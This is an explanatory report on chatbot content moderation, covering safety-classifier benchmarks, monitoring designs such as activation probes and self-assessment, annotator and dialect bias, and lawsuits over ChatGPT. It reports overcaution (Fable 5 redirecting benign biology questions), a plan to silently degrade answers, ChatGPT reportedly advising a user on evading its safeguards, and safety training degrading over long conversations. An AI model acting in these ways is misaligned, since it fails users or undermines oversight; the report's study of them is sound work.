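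The harmless requests were also easy, since the researchers left out borderline cases. Ovalle and colleagues included such cases in a set of 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies. The same Qwen3Guard model, at the same strict setting, flagged 29.3% of the safe requests in that set. Part of the gap may arise because Qwen3Guard's built-in policy differs from the one behind the labels. At its looser setting, which ignores content it labels "controversial", the model flagged only 5.9% of the safe requests, but its detection rate in *BELLS-O* fell from 94.9% to 82.3%.

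The table gives results from Ovalle and colleagues. The last two columns show what each model caught when it could flag at most 5% of safe items.

| Filter | How it works | Computing per item (Iris = 1) | Safe requests flagged at default setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Scores only | 1.0 | 11.6% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Reads a policy, one-token verdict | 2.0 | 17.4% | 40.4% | 65.7% |
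| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Built-in policy, short label | 2.8 | 29.3% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Reads a policy, reasons first | 3.0 | 4.8% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General-purpose, reasons first | 5.3 | 8.6% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General-purpose, reasons first | 14.2 | 7.7% | 66.1% | 39.5% |

Reflection built both the top-scoring model and the test, and trained the model on the policy the test applies, so the model's lead deserves some caution. The differences among the other models are easier to trust. Even the top-scoring model, at its default setting, flagged more than a tenth of safe requests. A typical service would probably see a lower rate, because few of its users' messages come as close to violating the policy as the test's borderline cases.

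It is unclear whether written reasoning improves a filter enough to justify the extra time it takes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a reasoning filter took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a filter that gives only a label took 68 milliseconds and judged replies more accurately. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same base model with and without reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy, but adds that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit.

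Ovalle and colleagues found mixed results for longer reasoning. At the 5% limit, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 66.1% of harmful requests with long reasoning and 40.6% with brief reasoning, though the two runs used different server software. Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better with less reasoning.

To limit computation and delay, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its internal reasoning filter examines. In some circumstances the filter runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, but they may then see prohibited text before the filter has checked it.

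### What the filter gets to read

A filter that checks only the input can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it. But it has to classify a question before there is a reply to check, and many alarming questions get a harmless or helpful reply. An output filter checks the text the user would see.

Some models are much better at checking replies than requests, or the reverse. As a filter in *BELLS-O*, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of harmful requests and 92.1% of harmful replies. Ministral 3B, another small general-purpose model, wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless requests but 6.9% of harmless replies. The request and reply sets are not quite comparable, because Waibl and colleagues used an AI model to write all the replies, while people wrote many of the requests. The table above shows similar differences, with Iris stronger on replies and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b stronger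 on requests. A deployer needs separate figures for each check it plans to run.

Output checks that hold text back also have to run at least as fast as the model generates it. If the filter is slower, users see the reply at roughly the filter's speed, according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026). A filter that takes 10 seconds to decide would make this kind of checking impractical.

The best evidence on judging a request and its reply together comes from Anthropic's real traffic. Its "constitutional classifiers" learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules, and the ones in this study look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

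| Design | Share of live queries refused | Refusals per million | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 0.073% | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 0.038% | 380 | 150 |
| A cheap classifier first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 360 | 27.8 |
| A check of the model's internal activity first, then a classifier | 0.050% | 500 | 3.5 |

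A filter that read both sides of the exchange roughly halved refusals but needed 50% more computation. Splitting the filter into two stages removed most of that extra computation. In the final design, the first stage is a simple program called a probe, which checks the calculations the model is already making for signs of harmful content and so adds almost no work. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 queries per million, to the second stage, and the system refused about 500 of them. The first stage can produce many false positives because they lead to another automatic check instead of a refusal. A deployer that sent the first stage's flags to human reviewers would expose 110 times as many queries as one that sent only the refusals.

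Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in its final design than in the design that ran a low-compute filter followed by a stronger one, because the final design used an eighth of the computing power and resisted misuse better.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and that the extra computation required fell from 23.7% to about 1%. United Nations University describes the earlier refusal rate as roughly one legitimate query in 260, and the new rate would be one in 2,000. But the 0.38% figure comes from the original 2025 test, in which Anthropic found that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of harmless queries. Much of the reported drop in refusals therefore seems to come from something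 other than the new designs, perhaps a different threshold.

The paper also defines 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones. Requests for help with such weapons are presumably so rare that this figure is close to the share of harmless queries refused, but Anthropic does not report precision, the share of refused queries that were actually harmful. The results also do not show how well the same designs would handle sexual content or self-harm, where the line between permitted and prohibited text is often harder to draw.

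Some misuse becomes visible only over a whole conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude, after each reply, receives a short instruction to assess the conversation so far. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures rely on the classifier's labels, they would not reveal mistakes that the two models share. If violations were rare, a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations per million. The assessment includes a priority score, which lets reviewers read the most serious cases first and leave many of the others unopened.

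### What happens after a flag

As the AI Dungeon case showed, a wrongful ban does far more harm than a blocked message or a regenerated reply. A warning interrupts users only briefly, but it can wrongly accuse someone writing about their own abuse. Human review exposes the conversation to a stranger. At a precision of 8.7%, more than nine in ten automatic bans would fall on innocent users. Ovalle and colleagues point out that separate scores for each kind of harm let a team set different thresholds for different actions.

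When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a milder consequence for flagged requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company could tolerate that many flags because most of the affected users still got a competent answer.

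The errors mainly affected people with scientific questions. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter describes being moved to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?" At launch the safeguards redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist could be redirected all day, but an average across all users would hide this. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

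In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules on biology with advice from experts and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced them but could have missed more harmful requests, whereas better rules can in principle separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful content, but it gives no detection rate. Some of the remaining false positives are intentional, because Anthropic keeps a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

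Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. After two days of criticism, the company decided to visibly switch such requests to another model instead. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". It called its original choice the wrong trade-off. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, so a company that hides a safeguard loses one of its main ways of counting them.

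Users still lose privacy when a filter's errors have milder consequences. Correcting those errors requires examples of them, which are often private messages that broke no rule. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention with its strongest models, and gives reducing false positives as one reason.

### Why test scores may not carry over to live traffic

A filter's test score depends partly on whose rules the test labels follow. Ovalle and colleagues had two AI models compare the labels in public test sets with Reflection's own policy, and removed the 16% of requests whose labels both models rejected. With no change to the filter, Iris's average F1 score on requests rose from 0.816 to 0.941. A deployer whose policy differs from the test's may see a similar shift in either direction.

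Artificial test messages also distort scores. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model scored 97%, well ahead of its rivals, and Waibl and colleagues noticed that another Mistral model had written some of the harmful examples. After they had these examples rewritten, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed. The model had apparently been recognising a familiar writing style. *BELLS-O* also leaves out multi-turn conversations and real traffic.

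Real conversations from another service are a better but still imperfect guide to how often a filter will refuse in use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two filter designs so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, almost a twofold difference.

Ovalle and colleagues advise deployers to choose filter thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations. This works well for false positives, because a few hundred flagged messages are enough for a rough estimate of precision. Missed violations are much harder to count. If 0.1% of messages break the rules, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 random messages to find about ten violations, and a filter that catches 95% of violations would probably have missed at most one of them.

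## Tests of how training data changes errors

Training data can cause two problems. A filter that learned from wrong, one-sided or outdated labels will flag the wrong messages. A text-generating model that learned from prohibited text may produce more of it without being asked. These problems need different remedies. For example, cleaner fine-tuning stories would have reduced the prohibited text that AI Dungeon's model wrote, but would not have stopped the filter from flagging the mention of the laptop.

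### How a policy becomes labels

To train a classifier, a company divides its moderation policy into categories and pays annotators to label sample messages by category. The classifier learns to predict those labels, including the mistaken ones.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI labelled training data for the moderation model it offers to deployers. When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels impaired the model's training. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss borderline messages and rewrote the instructions afterwards. The agreement rate between annotators and auditors was useless as a quality check, because nearly all messages are harmless and even a careless annotator would label most of them correctly. Auditors instead checked ten messages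 per category that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the model rated as likely violations.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's request when they should judge the reply. Some rules are unclear. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. And some annotators understand the rule but have different views of what is harmful. Better instructions won't resolve these differences in values, and choosing labels by majority vote hides them.

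Agreement among annotators is often low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for prompts chosen because a strong filter had misjudged similar ones. Part of any filter's measured error therefore comes from disagreement among people about the right answer.

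The choice of annotators also matters. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight social groups, half from members of the group concerned and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Judged by the members' labels, existing tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average. The posts were machine-written, so the figures may differ for messages written by people.

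### Rare categories and artificial examples

Some violations are so rare that annotators hardly ever see them. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, 0.04% involved self-harm.

OpenAI used active learning to find more messages that broke its rules. Its existing model scored a large pool of real traffic, and annotators received the messages with high or uncertain scores, along with some random ones. About 40% of the messages selected this way broke a rule, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection.

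The company also had its GPT-3 model write training examples, with mixed results. Markov and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that combines precision and detection rate across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 carefully constructed artificial examples to public data raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 but lowered it for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. In a separate trial, adding a large amount of unchecked artificial text made the model worse.

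Real messages helped far more. Adding 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's own traffic raised the score for hateful content to 0.843 and the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. OpenAI masked personal details in the messages, but outside annotators still read the messages. Outside annotators also read user text in the labelling work that led to the 2021 leak of AI Dungeon stories.

### Identity words and dialects

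Early versions of OpenAI's model classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Hateful text often names the group it attacks, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as evidence of hate. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful. OpenAI added artificial sentences that applied the same insults to people and to objects such as a "black blanket", to teach the model that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough to make a sentence hateful. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

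Dialect can cause a filter to make errors even when a message names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. A deployer that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this problem, since accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive.

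Sap and colleagues then tested whether the annotators' lack of information was partly to blame. When annotators were told nothing about dialect, 42.5% of their ratings said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% when they were told the tweet's likely dialect. The researchers inferred dialect from vocabulary, and three-quarters of the annotators were white, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In a follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' race did not affect how they rated posts in African American English, but those with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate them as toxic. Recruiting a racially mixed group of annotators may therefore not be enough to prevent biased ratings.

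The problem persisted in 2025, when *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used open model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. It also affects chatbot training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training, and found them about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American English.

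### The 2025 audit of commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services available to deployers for these faults: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API, and Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In 2024 they sent about five million queries drawn from four English test sets. Civil Comments contains long comments with explicit abuse, and HateXplain contains short explicit posts. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. Much of ToxiGen is machine-written.

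In the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that a service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
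| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The figure of 33.2% for the share of hateful ToxiGen texts that OpenAI missed looks wrong. Half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, and Hartmann and colleagues put OpenAI's accuracy on the full set at 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

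No service did well on all four sets. Thresholds explain some of the errors. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it usually gave them higher scores than the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

The services tended to over-moderate text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only half were hateful. The services tended to under-moderate hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. They made both kinds of error with LGBTQIA+ people, flagging harmless text about them and missing implicit hate against them.

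These differences might arise only because the texts about some groups were harder to judge. To check, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group named in a sentence. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score most consistently, while words for Latinx people usually scored slightly lower than the equivalents for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. The researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Many false positives were neutral statements that mentioned a group, replies condemning hate speech, or slurs that a group had reclaimed. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made the services more likely to miss hateful texts.

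The audit describes the services as they were in 2024 and used public posts and artificial sentences, not private chatbot conversations. Still, someone asking a chatbot for advice about coming out, or describing abuse they have suffered, is likely to use words that caused these errors. If the service stores or reviews flagged conversations, that person also loses more privacy than other users.

### Languages other than English

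Only about 5% of OpenAI's 2022 training examples were not in English. Newer filters cover far more languages, but Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that coverage does not guarantee accuracy. They tested five open filters in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and on hateful sentences without slurs or swear words.

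The filter Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which had the best results in *BELLS-O*, missed 8.6% of hateful sentences in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so counting only false positives would have made Hindi speakers seem the best treated. PolyGuard, another filter, was trained on data that included Arabic and Hindi, but in both languages it was little better than chance at distinguishing hateful sentences from harmless ones. Two of the three researchers work for a safety vendor, and the filters' makers designed them to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, but the gaps between languages are still too large to dismiss.

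Many developers extend a filter to other languages by translating its English training examples. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter meant for 100 languages whose developers translated the training data into 13 of them. Translation is cheap, but translated sentences may not resemble what people type, especially when they mix languages or use another script. A filter trained on fewer examples can also perform better. The filter in *CultureGuard* (2025) was trained on 386,661 examples in nine languages and scored 1.28% higher than PolyGuard, which had a much larger training set.

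Targeted training can apparently close most of the gap with English on ordinary test sets. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for ten Indian languages that are only about 0.01 lower than for English. Sabadin and colleagues' results for Hindi were much worse, possibly because they chose sentences with misleading wording.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

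### When the policy changes

A label records whether a message broke the rules that applied when an annotator read it. If a story service that allowed graphic violence decides to prohibit it, every graphically violent passage that annotators marked as permitted is now mislabelled, and a classifier trained on those labels will keep allowing such passages. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling old data is often impractical.

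*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each message with a library of labelled cases. After a policy change, a search finds the cases that may be affected, and moderators relabel only those, which reduces their work. But the library grows from real messages, so the company has to keep those messages.

If a filter reads a written policy, editing the policy should be enough to change its verdicts. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that each message broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised filter, switched only 36% of the time. It seems to have learned a fixed idea of harm in training, which the written policy often failed to override.

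Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found a similar problem with posts from the social network Bluesky. Human reviewers judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts to be violations. Llama Guard, a filter trained on its own fixed categories, had an F1 score of 0.14 with those categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44. Shieldstral, which its makers trained to apply whatever policy it receives, flagged 34.2% of the posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. For Gemini 3.5, the best general-purpose model, 55% of flags were correct. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 violations, and the study did not test what happens when a policy changes.

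In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) try to stop a filter from simply memorising what counts as harmful by training it on contradictory examples, in which the right label depends on the policy. They report that their small model matched or beat much larger ones in seven areas of harm, though the two lead researchers work for the company that developed the model.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can still outperform a model that reads the policy, as long as the policy stays the same. Ovalle and colleagues found that the Iris classifier, which receives no policy when it runs, outperformed models that were given the full policy text. A deployer whose filter reads the policy also needs some newly labelled messages after each revision to test whether the filter follows the new rules, because the old test labels reflect the previous ones.

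### What the generating model learned

If ordinary scenes in a model's training text sometimes turn sexual, the model may write scenes that do the same, even when the user hasn't asked for it. A small chance per reply adds up over a long conversation. If 0.2% of replies contained prohibited text, a story with 100 replies would have about an 18% chance of containing some.

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on a small amount of harmful text. The models' replies became significantly more toxic when the input was in African American English, but changed little when it was in standard American English. A deployer that tested only standard English could miss this increase.

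Developers try to remove unsafe text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content, deleting sensitive personal information and removing duplicate text, which a model is more likely to memorise. Such filters make mistakes. A classifier for harmful web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reached an F1 score of 85%.

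Such filters also remove text the model needs. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they describe. The methods reduced harmful content but also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major training sets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. A biased filter can thus leave the next model with fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

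How well filtering works depends on what a developer wants to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text related to biological threats lacked dangerous knowledge and were hard to teach it through retraining. Filtering for toxicity gave less durable protection. In two studies the paper cites, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. One proposed explanation is that a model must understand harmful text to avoid producing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) therefore describes rewriting some harmful passages to explain the harm.

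Prohibited sexual content is probably more like toxicity than like specialised biological knowledge, because a model can combine ordinary facts and words into a scene that was not in its training data. Filtering that data should make such scenes less likely to appear unprompted, but a determined user may still be able to obtain them. Most deployers cannot change the pretraining data of a model they rent, but they can check their own fine-tuning texts before using them.

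## Moderation failures in court filings and incident reports

Court filings and press investigations show what a company did after its filter assessed a real user's message, whereas controlled tests measure how often a filter misclassifies messages chosen by researchers. Filings and investigations also reveal failures unrelated to a filter's accuracy, such as a written rule that permits harmful conversations or a software update that changes a chatbot's behaviour overnight.

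The claims in these sources differ in strength. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judge who lets a claim proceed has decided only that those allegations, if true, could support it. A company's admission is better evidence, at least about its own conduct. The main lawsuits described here have produced very few findings of fact, which a judge or jury makes after weighing the evidence.

### Detected but not acted on: Raine v. OpenAI

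Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the first wrongful-death case against the company. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for the probability of self-harm and flagged 377 messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, had recorded that he was 16.

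If these figures are right, even a filter that acted only above 90% would have flagged 23 messages from one account, so the threshold was not the main problem. A rising number of flags from a 16-year-old is much stronger evidence than a single flag, which can easily be a mistake. To use that evidence, a service has to add up flags across messages and decide what happens at a given total. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines allege that no such system interrupted their son's conversations, although OpenAI did block requests for copyrighted text.

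The figures come from the plaintiffs, however, and a score does not prove that anyone at OpenAI saw it. The parents also describe a serious false negative, with Courthouse News quoting their claim that the last image their son uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of earlier messages on the subject. A check that scores only the image cannot take those messages into account.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued in its answer to the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's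 suicide*. These arguments bear on legal responsibility but do not contradict the claim that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger. More than 100 suggestions to seek help would mean that the model had repeatedly detected the risk and that the conversations continued anyway.

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before the death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, OpenAI relaxed them twice, both times because it wanted more user engagement, and the legal theory has moved from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's own policy documents, which can establish what the rules were and when they changed, but the company's motive is an inference that a court would have to test.

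In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged outside court that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. One plausible reason is that the model receives the earlier conversation again with each request, so a long history can influence its reply more than its safety training does. Single-message tests such as *BELLS-O* cannot detect this problem.

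OpenAI also conceded that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The fault in the classifier, which is supposed to catch bad replies, is separate from the fault in the model that writes them. A long conversation about self-harm could be exposed to both.

No jury has heard the Raine case. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it coordinated with other lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, filed three more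 suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and Texas sued under its consumer protection laws.

### What OpenAI changed for teenagers and people in distress

The Raines want the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors, and automatically end conversations about self-harm methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI has adopted milder versions of some of these measures. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings, but not read the conversations. If the system and trained reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but it shares only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

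Parental controls work only for families that set them up, so OpenAI also planned to estimate users' ages. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a system that switches users to a more protected version of ChatGPT if it predicts they are under 18. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets no extra protection, while an adult misclassified as a teenager loses access to permitted material and may have to submit a selfie or identity document to regain it, which gives another company sensitive data to store.

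OpenAI has also tried to fix the weakness in long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update in May meant to recognise risk that emerges gradually. In April, the company had said that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support.

The evidence that these measures work comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. After changes in autumn 2025, the share of replies about suicide that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also reported that the new model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. This is a real improvement on the problem the company had admitted. But OpenAI wrote both the test and the standard, and a reply can meet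 the standard without helping the user. The results do not show whether fewer users came to harm.

Even a low failure rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The 9% failure rate for test replies can't be applied to that figure, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the test.

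Some of these measures could also do harm. Notifying parents may help a teenager whose parents are supportive but endanger one whose parents are causing the distress. Automatically ending a conversation would stop the model from giving dangerous answers, but it would also cut off people who had just asked for help, were grieving, or were writing fiction.

### Detected but not reported: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

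On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The shooter opened a second account and kept using the service.

OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and the company banned it. After the shooting, OpenAI said that it had considered contacting the police in 2025 but had decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the company's rule at the time, which allowed reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. Such a rule tends to exclude people who are months away from acting. The ban also did little to prevent further use, since the shooter needed only a new account.

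In April 2026 Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. His letter confirms that OpenAI did not report the account, but it does not establish that a report would have prevented the attack. That would have depended on what the police could lawfully have done with the report eight months in advance. It is also unfair to judge the rule by this case alone, because OpenAI bans other accounts over violent content and most of their owners presumably never attack anyone.

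Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). That autumn, the magazine Mother Jones had already described some of the conversations. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards. Outsiders may be able to check this against the released logs.

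Judge Corley has not decided whether OpenAI was negligent, but the judge rejected the company's three arguments for keeping the logs sealed. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The province opposed sealing, the police had not asked for it, and OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. A living user with a lawyer might have a stronger case for sealing, since the judge noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Still, the order gives people less reason to assume that US law protects chatbot conversations as it protects email.

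### New rules on contacting the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (late April 2026) describes broader rules. Reviewers read the surrounding conversation as well as the flagged exchange, and look for patterns over time. More serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI still reports only an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. The company also tries to detect and block new accounts opened by people it has banned. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that the announcement did not mention Tumbler Ridge, though the changes to the reporting criteria and the handling of banned users both address what went wrong there.

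On October 30 OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, about two a day, and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the new rules prevented violence or mainly produced more reports.

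OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, so he was arrested around June 20, before the quarter began. The case therefore cannot be one of the roughly 200 referrals OpenAI described, unless the company reported him again.

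The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had introduced or encouraged an idea, or whether the exchange was part of a story. AI Dungeon players faced a similar problem in 2021, when Latitude banned some of them for text its model had written. A chatbot user who is wrongly reported risks arrest as well as the loss of an account, and the appeals process that OpenAI describes for its enforcement decisions cannot undo an arrest.

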